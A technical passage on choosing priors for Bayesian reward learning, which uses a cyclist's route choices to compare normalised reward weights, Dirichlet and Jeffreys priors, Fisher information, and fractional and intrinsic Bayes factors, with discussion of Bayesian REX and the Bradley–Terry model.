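It should also give the scale at which the conclusion changes. For the cyclist's 9–1 record and a normal prior, the Bayes factor favours a free θ over indifference at every s up to about 45. It is above 3 for s between about 0.5 and 15, and it peaks at 10.4 when s is about 2.25. So no normal prior centred on zero, whatever its scale, can make this record favour a free θ by more than 10.4 to 1. To conclude from this record that she is indifferent, we would have to believe beforehand that, if she has any preference at all, there is about a 92% chance that she would choose her preferred route more than 99% of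 the time. Few people would accept that for a choice of routes, so the direction of the result is safe, but its strength still depends on s.

For the 10–0 record, the Bayes factor rises with s, from 5.6 at s = 0.5 towards 512. A fair summary is that it is at least 71 for any s of 1.5 or more. Quoting only the limit of 512 would give the most extreme value these priors can produce.

When both models have free parameters, the analyst should vary their prior scales separately as well as together. Widening both priors at the same rate can leave the Bayes factor unchanged and make it look robust, even though it depends on the ratio of their widths. A table with one scale along each side shows this dependence. With many parameters, a modest range of scales can produce a huge range of Bayes factors. If that range includes values well above and well below 1, the analyst should report that the choices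 do not settle which model is better, even if the estimates within each model hardly change.

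## Fixing the scale of the reward function itself

A learner can rescale reward functions to a standard size, for example by dividing each one's weights by the length of its weight vector, and let the inverse temperature β represent the scale. This works for any reward function that is not zero everywhere. Reward-learning researchers call this normalising the rewards. It is different from normalising a prior, which means making the prior integrate to one and is impossible for a flat prior over all weights. The rescaled reward functions form a bounded set, so a flat prior over them is proper.

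### Splitting the weights into a direction and a β

The first step is to rule out changes to the reward function that don't affect choices, such as adding a constant to every reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy.

The second step is to restrict the remaining weights to a standard size. They can lie on the unit sphere, where their squares add up to 1, in the unit ball, where their squares add up to at most 1, or on the simplex, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The ball still lets the scale of the reward function vary, but this makes little difference with many features, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 20 dimensions, half of the volume lies beyond 97% of the radius.

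The learner then puts a prior on this set, usually uniform or Dirichlet, and either fixes β or gives it a prior of its own. Choices depend only on β times the reward, so any unrestricted weight vector is equivalent to a unit vector with a suitable β.

Economists who study travel choices fix the scale in a similar way. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that the usual logit model fixes the amount of noise and estimates every coefficient, but one can equally well fix the cost coefficient at −1 and estimate the scale. The other coefficients are then amounts of money. For the cyclist, we could fix the weight of a minute at −1. The weight of avoiding lorries would then be the number of minutes she would give up to avoid them, and β would measure how strongly she reacts to an extra minute.

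Most people could argue sensibly about a prior on that number of minutes. But the number has no upper limit, so this version doesn't give a bounded set. It also can't represent someone who doesn't care about time. Hess makes the same point about travellers who ignore cost, and adds that a cost coefficient close to zero leads to very large valuations.

### Unit-length weights in Bayesian REX

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses unit-length weights in Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), a method that learns to play Atari games from ranked demonstrations without seeing the score. A neural network first learns to summarise the game screen in 64 features. The method then freezes the network and infers only the 64 weights that turn the features into a reward.

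The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, applied to pairs of demonstrations. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs. To propose a new weight vector, the sampler adds Gaussian noise to the current one and divides the result by its length, which puts it back on the unit sphere. Each demonstration's features need summing only once, so the sampler can produce 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training for a single sample, because it must work out optimal play for every candidate reward. The resulting agents scored higher than the best demonstration in all five games tested.

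Brown and colleagues normalise the weights to compare policies' predicted returns (total reward over a game) on a fixed scale. These returns can still be large with unit-length weights, because a return adds up features over every step. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps. Its predicted return averages 102.5 over the posterior, but the fifth percentile is −1,557. Two partly trained policies average 17.1 and 57.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, someone comparing two policies with a gap of about 40 would practically never prefer the worse one, whereas a cyclist with β = 1 and unit-length weights takes her worse route 27% of the time. The error rate at a given β therefore depends on how large the features are, even when the weights have unit length.

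Raising every return equally leaves Brown and colleagues' likelihood unchanged, but at a fixed β, doubling every return doubles the log odds of every preference. Their description of the likelihood as "invariant to affine transformations" of the rewards is therefore true of such shifts but not of changes of scale. Skalse and colleagues prove which reward changes leave a Boltzmann-rational person's choices the same, and changes of scale are not among them. Fixing both β and the length of the weights thus assumes something about how consistently people choose.

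Brown and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian IRL on 100 random grid worlds, each with 36 squares and four binary features, and set β to 50 for both methods. The table gives the learned policy's average loss relative to the optimal policy after 2, 10 and 30 demonstrations.

| Method and demonstrations | 2 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, random but ranked | 1.779 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
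| Bayesian IRL, suboptimal | 3.512 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal, ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

Bayesian REX needs about ten ranked demonstrations to match Bayesian IRL given optimal ones. When both methods receive suboptimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL never catches up. This must be partly because it does not use the ranking, but β = 50 probably makes things worse, because it makes the learner assume that a demonstrator moving at random hardly ever makes a mistake. A learner that could lower β might at least have stayed close to its prior.

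The shared value of 50 doesn't mean equal noise either, because Bayesian IRL multiplies the Q-values of single moves by it, while Bayesian REX multiplies the total reward of paths up to 20 steps long.

### A fixed β and the cyclist's Bayes factors

These experiments test estimation. Fixing β has a larger effect on model comparison, as the example of the cyclist's ten mornings shows. With one parameter, the unit sphere consists of two points, θ = 1 and θ = −1, and we give each a probability of one half. The table compares this model with indifference. In the last row, β has an exponential prior with mean 1.

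| β | Bayes factor, 9–1 | Bayes factor, 10–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 22 |
| 2.2 | 19.8 | 179 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 479 |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 512 |
| Exponential prior | 7.1 | 57 |

At β = 50, one morning on the main road makes the learner practically certain that she has no preference. That value may suit a simulated agent that plans perfectly, but it would be a very bad choice for a commuter. Giving β a prior avoids this, because the learner can then explain the exception by a lower β. The exponential prior on β gives exactly the same model as a Laplacian prior on an unrestricted θ, with density exp(−∣θ∣)/2, so we still have to choose a scale, this time for β.

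### Dirichlet priors

The hierarchical model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf restricts the reward function to the simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and gives it a Dirichlet prior, the standard distribution on that set. They prefer this to the separate priors on each reward in their earlier work because it is more constrained and, in their view, clearly separates the reward function from β.

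One of their algorithms shows a practical benefit of proper priors. It draws many reward functions and values of β from the prior and weights each draw by the probability of the demonstrations under it. The average of these probabilities, which the algorithm already needs to normalize the weights, estimates the evidence. The algorithm can't use an improper prior because there is no way to sample from one.

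Requiring the rewards to sum to 1 does not fully separate them from β, because the additive constant is still free. For example, rewards of 1 for the canal path and 0 for the main road with β = 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 with β = 10. Both pairs sum to 1, and β times the difference is 2 in both cases. With any number of states, adding a positive constant to every reward and dividing by the new total gives another point on the simplex with smaller differences, which a larger β offsets. We can avoid this by removing the constant before normalizing, for instance by shifting the rewards so that the lowest is zero.

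*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) also uses a Dirichlet prior, for a robot that learns which terrain to avoid. It makes the weights add up to 1 with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each raw weight and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This removes a constant added to all the raw weights, but not their scale. For example, the raw weights (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same point on the simplex, while (2, 4, 6) gives a more lopsided one.

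Ellis and colleagues limit β to the range from 0 to 1 and describe 1 as optimal behaviour. If the weights sum to 1, a person with β = 1 choosing once between two terrains would take the better one at most 73% of the time. Behaviour at β = 1 can look close to optimal only when a path is long enough for the differences in reward to add up.

### Direction and reliability

Once the learner has removed the constant and the scale, the direction of the weights describes what the person prefers, and β describes how reliably she acts on it. The data can determine the direction even when the prior on β is very vague. If β is uniform from 0 to some large limit M, the cyclist's 9–1 record favours a preference for the canal over one for the road by 511 to 1, and raising M further hardly changes this ratio.

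The split also helps when the learner has several kinds of data. Jeon and colleagues give each kind of feedback, such as a demonstration or a correction, its own β. The data determine only the product of each β and the size of the rewards. Fixing that size gives every β a definite value, so we can see which kind of feedback is more reliable.

A learner can fit β and still fail to find the right direction. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated people with systematic biases, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism. In some of these settings, even with β fitted, every candidate reward explained the biased behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one.

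### An unbounded β

β has no natural upper limit, so someone who wants to avoid choosing one might give it a flat prior over all positive numbers. This brings the improper prior back. For the cyclist, a direction of 1 or −1 with β flat from 0 to M is the same as θ flat from −M to M. The Bayes factors are therefore the ones we had for the cut-off prior, and for the 9–1 record the Bayes factor against indifference again tends to zero as M grows.

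Fixing the scale does help when there is more than one parameter. A flat prior on d unrestricted weights implies a density on β proportional to βᵈ⁻¹, because there is more space at larger distances from zero. A flat density on β itself puts much less weight on extreme values. If every direction makes some observed choice strictly worse than an alternative, the evidence then falls as 1/M instead of 1/Mᵈ, whatever the number of features.

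If two models with 2 and 20 features both meet this condition, their Bayes factor with unrestricted weights would grow like M¹⁸ in favour of the smaller model. If we restrict the weights to directions and put a flat prior on β, the Bayes factor approaches a finite value as M grows. We could also give β the same improper prior in both models, since the prior's arbitrary constant cancels when both models share β, but it would not cancel in a comparison with indifference, which has no β.

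All this assumes that a given β describes equally consistent behaviour in both models. If the 20-feature model needs a β three times as large for the same consistency, using the same limit M for both makes the Bayes factor wrong by a factor of three. A log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/β, doesn't change under such a rescaling, but it puts infinite weight near β = 0.

### Units and repeated features

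A uniform prior on directions depends on how we code the features. As Hess points out, entering travel time in hours instead of minutes doesn't make it a different model. However, this change of units does alter a uniform prior on the sphere.

Suppose the canal path takes two minutes longer and has no lorries. The cyclist's reward function has one weight for time saved, measured in minutes, and one for avoiding lorries. Both are non-negative, and together they form a vector of length 1. Our prior makes every direction in this quarter circle equally likely. She prefers the canal if the lorry weight is more than twice the time weight, which has a prior probability of 30%. If we use the same prior but measure time in seconds, the lorry weight has to be more than 120 times the time weight, and the probability drops to 0.5%. If we measure time in hours, the probability is 98%.

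With a very large β, the Bayes factor for the 10–0 record against indifference is 1,024 times this prior probability, or about 1,002 in hours, 302 in minutes and 5 in seconds. All three priors are proper and all three Bayes factors are finite, but the factors differ by up to almost 200 times because of the choice of unit, which has nothing to do with her.

Recording the same thing twice has a similar effect. Lorries are noisy, so someone might add noise as a third feature that is present exactly when lorries are. If time is measured in minutes and all directions are again equally likely, this raises the prior probability that she prefers the canal from 30% to 54%.

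The usual way to keep the choice of units from affecting the prior is to divide each feature by its spread across the available options. Minutes and seconds then lead to the same prior. But the spread depends on which options are listed. If we add a scenic route that takes an hour, the spread of travel times grows, and the prior on her choice between the canal and the road changes even if she never considers the scenic route. This violates Whelan's requirement that deleting an option should not change the prior on the others. Dividing by the spread also doesn't correct for features that we have counted twice.

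### Two features and twenty

Even with well-chosen units, the number of features affects how noisy the choices are. If d weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, each weight is 1/√d, which is 0.71 for 2 features and 0.22 for 20.

Now suppose the two routes take equally long and differ in only one feature, the lorries. One model has 2 features and the other has 20. The extra features are the same on both routes, so they can't affect her choice. Both models use a uniform prior on the unit sphere and β = 5. The table also includes the 20-feature model with β raised by a factor of √10, to 15.8, to compensate for its smaller weights. The third column gives the chance that she takes the better route if all the weights are equal, and the last two give the Bayes factors against indifference.

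| Features | β | Takes the better route | Bayes factor, 9–1 | Bayes factor, 10–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 97% | 9.1 | 304 |
| 20 | 5 | 75% | 7.6 | 39 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 97% | 9.4 | 238 |

With the same β, the 10–0 record favours the 2-feature model over the 20-feature one by about 8 to 1, although the two models agree about everything that differs between the routes. Most of this preference comes from keeping β the same, though it could easily be mistaken for a reasonable penalty on complexity. Raising β reduces the ratio to 1.3. The a remaining preference comes from the shape of the prior, because a single weight is often close to 1 or −1 in two dimensions but has a bell-shaped distribution around zero in 20.

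Multiplying β by √(d/2) isn't a general solution. If the routes differed by one unit in every feature, some for better and some for worse, the reward difference would have a typical size of 1 in both models. The same β would then be about right for both, and raising it to 15.8 would make the person in the 20-feature model far too decisive. The right correction depends on how many features the options differ in, which can change from one choice to the next.

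Restricting rewards to the simplex shrinks the differences between them even faster as the number of rewards grows. Under a flat Dirichlet prior, the difference between two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.58 with 2 rewards and 0.069 with 20. At β = 5, an agent facing a difference of one standard deviation chooses the better option 95% of the time with 2 rewards and 59% of the time with 20.

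Leaving the weights unrestricted creates a different scaling problem. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) bases its prior on independent standard normal weights and has a separate β. The prior on any one weight is then the same for 2 features as for 20, so choices between options that differ in only one feature are equally noisy in both cases. But the typical length of the weight vector grows like √d, where d is the number of features, so choices between options that differ in every feature become less noisy as features are added.

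Measuring β separately does not remove the difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, because choices alone don't identify it. We could watch someone do a task whose rewards we know, but the β we estimated would be in the units of those rewards. To use it with unit-length weights, we would need to know the length of the known reward's weight vector in the new features, and that length depends on how the features are coded.

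Restricting what the rewards imply about actions is more promising than restricting the weights. Lazzati and Metelli cap the value of each state and the amount by which any action falls short of the best one. A uniform prior over the region they propose for optimal experts makes each inferior action's shortfall uniformly distributed between zero and the cap, regardless of the number of states. If we use that prior for a Boltzmann-rational person, a shortfall cap of 4.6/β means that her odds of choosing one action over another never exceed about 99 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli leave the caps to the user, but people can at least discuss odds of 99 to 1 without knowing how the features are coded.

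## Jeffreys priors for choice data

Lazzati and Metelli make their prior independent of how features are coded by restricting what the rewards imply about actions. In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a more general rule, which derives the prior from the probability model for the data. The resulting prior is improper in many problems, but for a person's choices between two options it is proper, and nobody has to choose its width.

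### Fisher information

Jeffreys's rule uses Fisher information, which measures how much we can expect to learn about a parameter from an experiment. For a single parameter θ it is

I(θ) = −E[d² ln p(D | θ) / dθ²],

where E averages over all the records D that the experiment could produce if θ were the true value. When the information is high, the log likelihood usually has a sharp peak. When it is low, the log likelihood is nearly flat.

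For one choice between the canal path and the main road, with β = 1, the information is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). This is 0.25 at θ = 0 and 0.0066 at θ = 5, a ratio of about 38. We learn little about θ from a cyclist with a strong preference, because she takes the canal path almost every time whether θ is 5 or 6.

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes the same rule as transforming the parameter until the information is constant, then putting a flat prior on the transformed parameter.

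Jeffreys' rule gives the same prior whichever parameter we start from. If we describe her preference by φ instead of θ, the information about φ is I(θ)(dθ/dφ)². The square root of the information is therefore multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, as a probability density is under the same change of parameter. Flat priors lack this invariance. For instance, a flat prior on θ is Haldane's prior on the choice probability, which is far from flat.

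Statisticians disagree about how much this invariance matters. In *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), José Bernardo says he would not seriously consider a rule without it. *On a Class of Objective Priors from Scoring Rules* (Leisen, Villa and Walker, 2017) argues that lacking it has no practical consequences, since an analyst only ever uses one parameterisation. It does have consequences in reward learning, because two analysts can easily enter travel time in different units.

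Jeffreys priors are usually improper. Gaussian measurements are equally informative about every value of the mean, so the Jeffreys prior is flat over the whole line. Leisen and colleagues write that priors of this kind are improper "with very few exceptions". *Meta-analysis with Jeffreys priors* considers two versions of the prior, both improper. Improper Jeffreys priors leave Bayes factors undefined for the same reason as any other improper prior.

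Cousins notes that Jeffreys used a separate approach, rather than this rule, to choose priors for comparing models. For testing whether a normal mean is zero, Jeffreys recommended a Cauchy prior, which is proper.

### Two options

Choice data are different because the information falls to zero at both ends of the scale. The area under √(σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ))) over the whole line is exactly π, so the Jeffreys prior for θ has the density

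√(σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ))) / π.

In terms of the probability p of taking the canal path, this prior has density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which is the Beta(½, ½) distribution. We can also see why it is proper by changing the parameter to 2 arcsin √p, for which the information is constant. The prior is flat in this parameter, which runs only from 0 to π, so it needs no cut-off.

Whelan gives a formula for the probability of any record under this prior. The cyclist's 10–0 record has probability 0.176, and the 9–1 record has probability 0.0093. Under indifference each has probability 1/1,024, so the Bayes factors over indifference are 180 and 9.5.

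The prior's standard deviation for θ is π, or about 3.1. Under this prior, 13% of comparisons are more than 99% certain, and ten choices are unanimous with probability 35%. A normal prior with standard deviation 3 gives similar probabilities, and its Bayes factors were 199 and 10.0.

The unit of time no longer matters either. With flat priors, the 9–1 record's Bayes factor for a free θ over the speed-only model ranged from 17 to 61,440, depending on the unit. With a Jeffreys prior in each model, it is about 135 in any unit.

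Still, Jeffreys' rule sets the scale without using any knowledge of cyclists, so records from other commuters would be a better guide where we have them.

### Logistic regression with many features

With several reward weights, Fisher information is a matrix, and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant. For one-off choices between two options, the matrix is X′WX. Each row of X holds the differences between the two options' features for one choice. W is diagonal, with an entry of p(1 − p) for each choice, where p is the probability of choosing the first option.

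Ibrahim and Laud (1991) showed that the Jeffreys prior is proper under mild conditions. *Objective Bayesian Variable Selection for Binomial Regression Models with Jeffreys's Prior* (Chen, Ibrahim and Kim, 2008) shows that for logistic regression, the condition is that X has full rank. In our setting, this means that every change to the weights alters the odds of at least one of the choices on offer. The condition does not depend on which options the person picked, so when it holds, the prior and posterior are both proper even if the choices are separable.

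Chen and colleagues also prove that the prior has a single peak, where all weights are zero. Its tails are heavier than those of any normal distribution but lighter than those of any t distribution, so every weight has a finite mean. This is an advantage over the Cauchy prior, another common default for logistic regression. Ghosh and colleagues prove that under independent Cauchy priors, a weight has no posterior mean if its feature alone separates the choices, as in the cyclist's 10–0 record.

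Under the Jeffreys prior, rescaling a feature leaves the evidence unchanged, and Chen and colleagues recommend the prior as a default for comparing models with different sets of features. To see how it treats flexible models, suppose we have ten choices, each between a different pair of routes, and a model with ten features whose differences are linearly independent. The determinant splits into one factor per choice, so the prior makes the ten choice probabilities independent, each with a Beta(½, ½) distribution. Every possible record then has evidence 1/1,024, and the Bayes factor over random choice is exactly 1, which was also the average for ten features under a very wide flat prior.

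The full-rank condition excludes some natural models. The cyclist's two routes differ in minutes and in lorries, but she faces the same pair every morning, so all the rows of X are identical. The determinant is therefore zero for any weights, and the rule gives no prior for the two-feature model. The same happens if we list noise as a separate feature that is present exactly when lorries are. We then have to merge the noise and lorry weights into one, which also avoids counting the lorries twice.

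*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2020) proves that if X has full rank, the weights that maximise the likelihood times the Jeffreys prior are always finite. Earlier researchers had seen this in simulations but had not proved it. These estimates also move the choice probabilities towards one half, compared with maximum likelihood.

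Kosmidis and Firth illustrate the result by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from the 2014–15 NBA season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. Standard software gave no warning and estimated the 76ers' ability as 19.24 below that of the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845. Both values should be infinite. A naive significance test would find no evidence of a difference between the two teams, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimates and standard errors are finite for every team.

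For the cyclist, the prior has the same effect as adding half a choice of each route to her record. The estimated probability that she takes the canal path is 86% after the 9–1 record and 95% after the 10–0 record. Maximum likelihood gives 90% and 100%.

Kosmidis and Firth warn that finite estimates can produce misleading confidence intervals. With ten choices, the largest possible estimate of θ is ln 21, or 3.04, and its standard error is 1.52, so a conventional 95% interval never extends above about 6. If the true θ is 7, the interval misses it whatever the ten choices are.

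### A log-uniform prior on β

The inverse temperature β is positive and sets a scale, and statisticians have a traditional prior for such parameters. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys took from Laplace the rule that a positive parameter σ should have a flat prior on its logarithm, which means a density proportional to 1/σ. He liked that the same rule applies to any power of σ, since some ways of measuring the charge of an electron give e and others give e².

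This log-uniform prior works for the spread of Gaussian measurements. If the measurements differ, a spread close to zero makes them almost impossible, and a very large spread makes any particular values very improbable. The likelihood therefore suppresses the infinite weight that the prior puts near zero and on very large spreads.

The prior gives an improper posterior for β whatever the person chose, for the same reason that a density of 1/s failed for the scale of the commuters' preferences. As β goes to zero, the likelihood of any ten choices between two options tends to 1/1,024, so the infinite weight near zero remains. If the choices are separable, the integral also diverges as β goes to infinity.

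This follows directly from the Boltzmann formula. Leisen and colleagues describe a similar published case, in which each of several measurements has its own true mean, the means vary with a spread τ, and τ has the prior 1/τ. That posterior is also improper, because the likelihood stays positive at τ = 0, where all the means are equal.

A sampler might never reveal the problem, because the integral diverges slowly. Suppose the cyclist's reward difference is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we cut off the log-uniform prior at some small β. For the 9–1 record, a cut-off at 10⁻⁶ puts about 29% of the posterior below β = 0.1, and putting half of it there takes a cut-off of about 10⁻¹³. If the prior also has a fixed upper limit, the Bayes factor over indifference tends to 1 as the lower cut-off goes to zero, because nearly all of the prior then describes someone who chooses at random.

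Jeffreys's own rule gives a proper prior here, not 1/β. If we know that the reward difference is 1, the Fisher information about β is σ(β)(1 − σ(β)), which is finite at zero.

### Choices with several steps

The published results on logistic regression concern one-off choices. We derive the points below about sequences, where a choice affects later rewards, by applying the definitions to Q-values.

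The Fisher information is zero along a flat direction, such as adding a constant to every state's reward, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero everywhere. The Jeffreys prior therefore does not exist under Ramachandran and Amir's model, which has one free reward per state. The learner has to remove every flat direction before it can use one, including those that exist only because the person never reaches certain states. Any way of removing them gives the same prior on everything that affects choices, whether the learner sets the main road's reward to zero or sets the average reward to zero.

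Q-values also have kinks where a change in the rewards changes the best continuation. The Q-value has no derivative there, so the Fisher information is undefined. These points have zero volume, so they don't affect any integral, but the prior density can jump from one side of a kink to the other.

The kinks do not make the prior improper. While the same policy remains optimal, every Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards, as in logistic regression. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the reward space splits into finitely many regions, each with one optimal policy. In each region, the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information is at most a sum of terms of the logistic form, each of which has a finite integral. The prior's total integral is therefore finite, provided the number of recorded choices is bounded.

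A proper prior can still be bad. Suppose the canal path passes a café, where the cyclist can stop or ride on. Let c be the reward of stopping minus the reward of riding on. The two routes are otherwise equally good, and we ignore discounting. If c is positive, the canal path is better by c. If c is negative, she would ride past the café, so the routes are equally good no matter how negative c is.

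If we record only her choices at the junction, the Fisher information about c is zero for every negative c. The Jeffreys prior then gives zero probability to her disliking the café, and so does the posterior, whatever she does. If we also record what she does at the café, the prior gives a 66% probability to her liking it, and the density jumps by a factor of 1.7 at c = 0. In both cases the learner favours her liking the café because that would be easier to detect.

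### A prior that depends on the questions

Fisher information is an average over the data an experiment could produce, so the Jeffreys prior depends on the experiment. In value learning, this means the prior over a person's reward parameters depends on the questions planned for that person.

In Whelan's example for the Bradley–Terry model, a walker chooses twice between the canal path and the main road. If these are the only two routes in the model, the Jeffreys prior gives a 75% probability that both choices are the same. If the model also includes the park route, and we plan to compare every pair of routes equally often, this probability rises to 78%, although neither choice involves the park. If she takes the canal path once and the main road once, adding the park lowers the Bayes factor over indifference from 0.50 to 0.43.

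Whelan assumes equal numbers of comparisons because the prior would otherwise treat some teams differently from others. We can extend his example by dropping that assumption. If we plan to ask only about canal versus park, the prior implies a 13% chance that she would choose one over the other more than 99% of the time. If we plan to ask about canal versus road and road versus park, the chance is 27%, because the difference in reward between canal and park is then the sum of two independent differences.

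A change in the features can matter much more. Suppose the only unknown is v, the value she places on an extra minute of riding, which may be negative. If the canal path takes two minutes longer, then θ = 2v, and the Jeffreys prior gives v a standard deviation of π/2, about 1.57. If it takes 20 minutes longer, the standard deviation is 0.157. Asking about a longer detour therefore makes the prior on v ten times narrower, even though the question doesn't change how much she cares about a minute.

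The Jeffreys prior can depend on when we plan to stop watching. In the comparison that gave 9.5, we planned to watch ten mornings. Suppose we had planned to watch until she first took the main road, and she did so on the tenth morning. The likelihood is the same, but with q as the probability of the main road, the Jeffreys prior is now proportional to 1/(q√(1 − q)), which Bernardo gives as an example of an improper prior on a bounded range. When q is small, we would expect to watch for a long time, which keeps the information high. On the scale of θ, the prior is √σ(θ), which levels off as θ grows, like a flat prior, so the Bayes factor over indifference is undefined.

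Lindley (2009), in *Comment*, objects to this averaging over possible records. He had attended Jeffreys's lectures in the 1940s, and he regards the averaging as an error that Jeffreys might have recognised. For Jeffreys, Lindley writes, a chance represented something real, and "ignorance of it should not depend on how it was to be studied". The rule violates the likelihood principle, under which two records with the same likelihood function should lead to the same conclusions. *Rejoinder* (2009) accepts the point and calls it the most standard example of such a violation. Kadane (2006) goes further and denies that the approach is objective or Bayesian.

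Bernardo replies that the prior is meant to show what we could conclude if our prior knowledge were such that the data dominated it, not to describe anyone's beliefs. What knowledge the data would dominate depends on the experiment, so the prior should change when the experiment does. He also argues, on practical grounds, that nobody can state honest beliefs about a large number of parameters, and that a convenient substitute may hide assumptions that dominate the result. *Error and Inference* (2011) instead defends such priors by counting the form of the experiment as part of the prior information.

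The reply is reasonable for estimation, where the Jeffreys posterior can serve as a benchmark alongside others. It is weaker for comparing reward models. The evidence for a model is the probability of her choices averaged over the prior, and we want that prior to represent what she might value. If the prior on v shrinks tenfold when we ask about longer detours, it represents a different view of her values, although we have learned nothing about her. In the café example, the prior excludes an ordinary preference only because the experiment could not detect it.

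Another problem arises when a learner chooses its questions as it goes, because its Jeffreys prior then changes after every question. *Accounting for parameter uncertainty in two-stage designs for Phase II dose-response studies* (2014) addresses the same problem in drug trials where researchers choose new doses halfway through. It computes the prior from a fixed, equally weighted grid of available doses instead of the doses patients receive. The prior is then set before the trial starts and no longer violates the likelihood principle.

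A value learner could do the same with a fixed list of reference choices. The prior would still be proper and would not depend on units, as long as the list satisfied the full-rank condition. But someone has to write the list, and the list sets the scale. If the reference choice is a two-minute detour, the cyclist's 10–0 record on her usual routes gives a Bayes factor of 180. If it is a 20-minute detour, the same record gives only 2.6. A list is still easier to check than a standard deviation chosen directly, because people can judge whether its choices resemble the ones the person actually faces.

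## Using part of the data to fix the missing constant

A list of reference choices sets the scale of a prior in advance. Other methods keep the improper prior and use a few choices, real or imaginary, to settle its arbitrary constant c. With a flat density of c on θ, the cyclist's 9–1 record gives a Bayes factor over indifference of

c × (1/9) / (1/1,024) = 113.8c.

We can judge the results against two limits. No proper prior can give a Bayes factor above 39.7, the value when she takes the canal path 90% of the time, which is the rate that makes her 9–1 record most probable. A proper prior that treats the two routes alike can't give more than half that, 19.8, because it must put as much weight on −θ as on θ, and if θ fits her record, −θ fits it very badly.

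### An imaginary pair of choices

*Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison* (O'Hagan, 1995) describes a method that David Spiegelhalter and Adrian Smith proposed in 1982. We imagine the smallest experiment that could give a proper posterior, and pick the outcome that most favours the simpler model. Such a small experiment can provide little support for the simpler model, so we set the Bayes factor for that outcome to 1 and solve for the missing constant c.

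The smallest experiment that gives the cyclist a proper posterior under a flat prior is two mornings, one on each route. The area under σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) is 1, so a flat prior of height c gives this outcome a marginal likelihood of c. Indifference gives it a probability of 1/4, so the Bayes factor against indifference is 4c. Setting this factor to 1 gives c = 1/4, and the Bayes factor for her real record is then 113.8/4 = 28.4.

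This is more than any even-handed proper prior could give. The mistake is setting the imaginary Bayes factor to 1. If she takes the canal path with probability p, one choice each way has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Every proper prior therefore gives a Bayes factor below 1 for this outcome, unless it puts all its probability on her being indifferent. For example, the factor is 2/3 if all values of p are equally likely.

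O'Hagan himself objects that someone has to design the imaginary experiment. In his example, a regression with one unknown slope, c goes to infinity or to zero depending on where we place the single imaginary observation. The same thing happens if the unknown is v, the value the cyclist places on an extra minute of riding. If her real detour is two minutes and we imagine choices about a two-minute detour, the Bayes factor is again 28.4. If we instead imagine a 20-minute detour, it is 284, about seven times the largest value that any proper prior can produce.

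### Training on real choices

James Berger and Luis Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor, published in 1996, uses real observations instead. Berger and Pericchi (2004), in *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection*, define a minimal training sample as a subset of the data that gives every model a proper posterior and contains no smaller subset that does. The analyst updates the improper priors on this sample, which removes their constants, and uses the resulting posteriors as priors for the remaining data. The intrinsic Bayes factor is the average of the resulting Bayes factors over all minimal training samples.

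In the 9–1 record, a minimal training sample consists of the main-road morning and one of the nine canal mornings. After these two, every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The remaining eight mornings, all on the canal path, have probability ∫p⁸ dp = 1/9 under the free model and 1/256 under indifference. The Bayes factor is 256/9 ≈ 28.4 in favor of the free model. All nine training samples give this value, so it doesn't matter how we average the results.

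The result matches the one from the imaginary pair because both methods divide by the Bayes factor for one choice each way. The problem is easier to see with real data. Every training sample includes her one morning on the main road, so the comparison is based only on the eight mornings left, when she never took it.

In an extreme case, this reverses the result. Suppose that under the rival model, the cyclist never errs and always takes the canal path. One morning on the main road refutes that model. But the training sample includes that morning, and the model predicts the remaining eight with certainty, so the intrinsic factor favours it by 9 to 1. Berger and Pericchi credit O'Hagan with pointing out this failure in 1997. It matters for reward learning because perfect choice is the limit of the Boltzmann model as β goes to infinity.

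The method does solve the problem of units. With flat priors, the Bayes factor for a free θ over the speed-only model depended on the unit of time. After training on one choice each way, the speed-only model makes every p from 0 to 1/2 equally likely, whatever the unit. The other eight mornings then have probability 1/2,304 under that model and 1/9 under the free one, so the Bayes factor is always 256.

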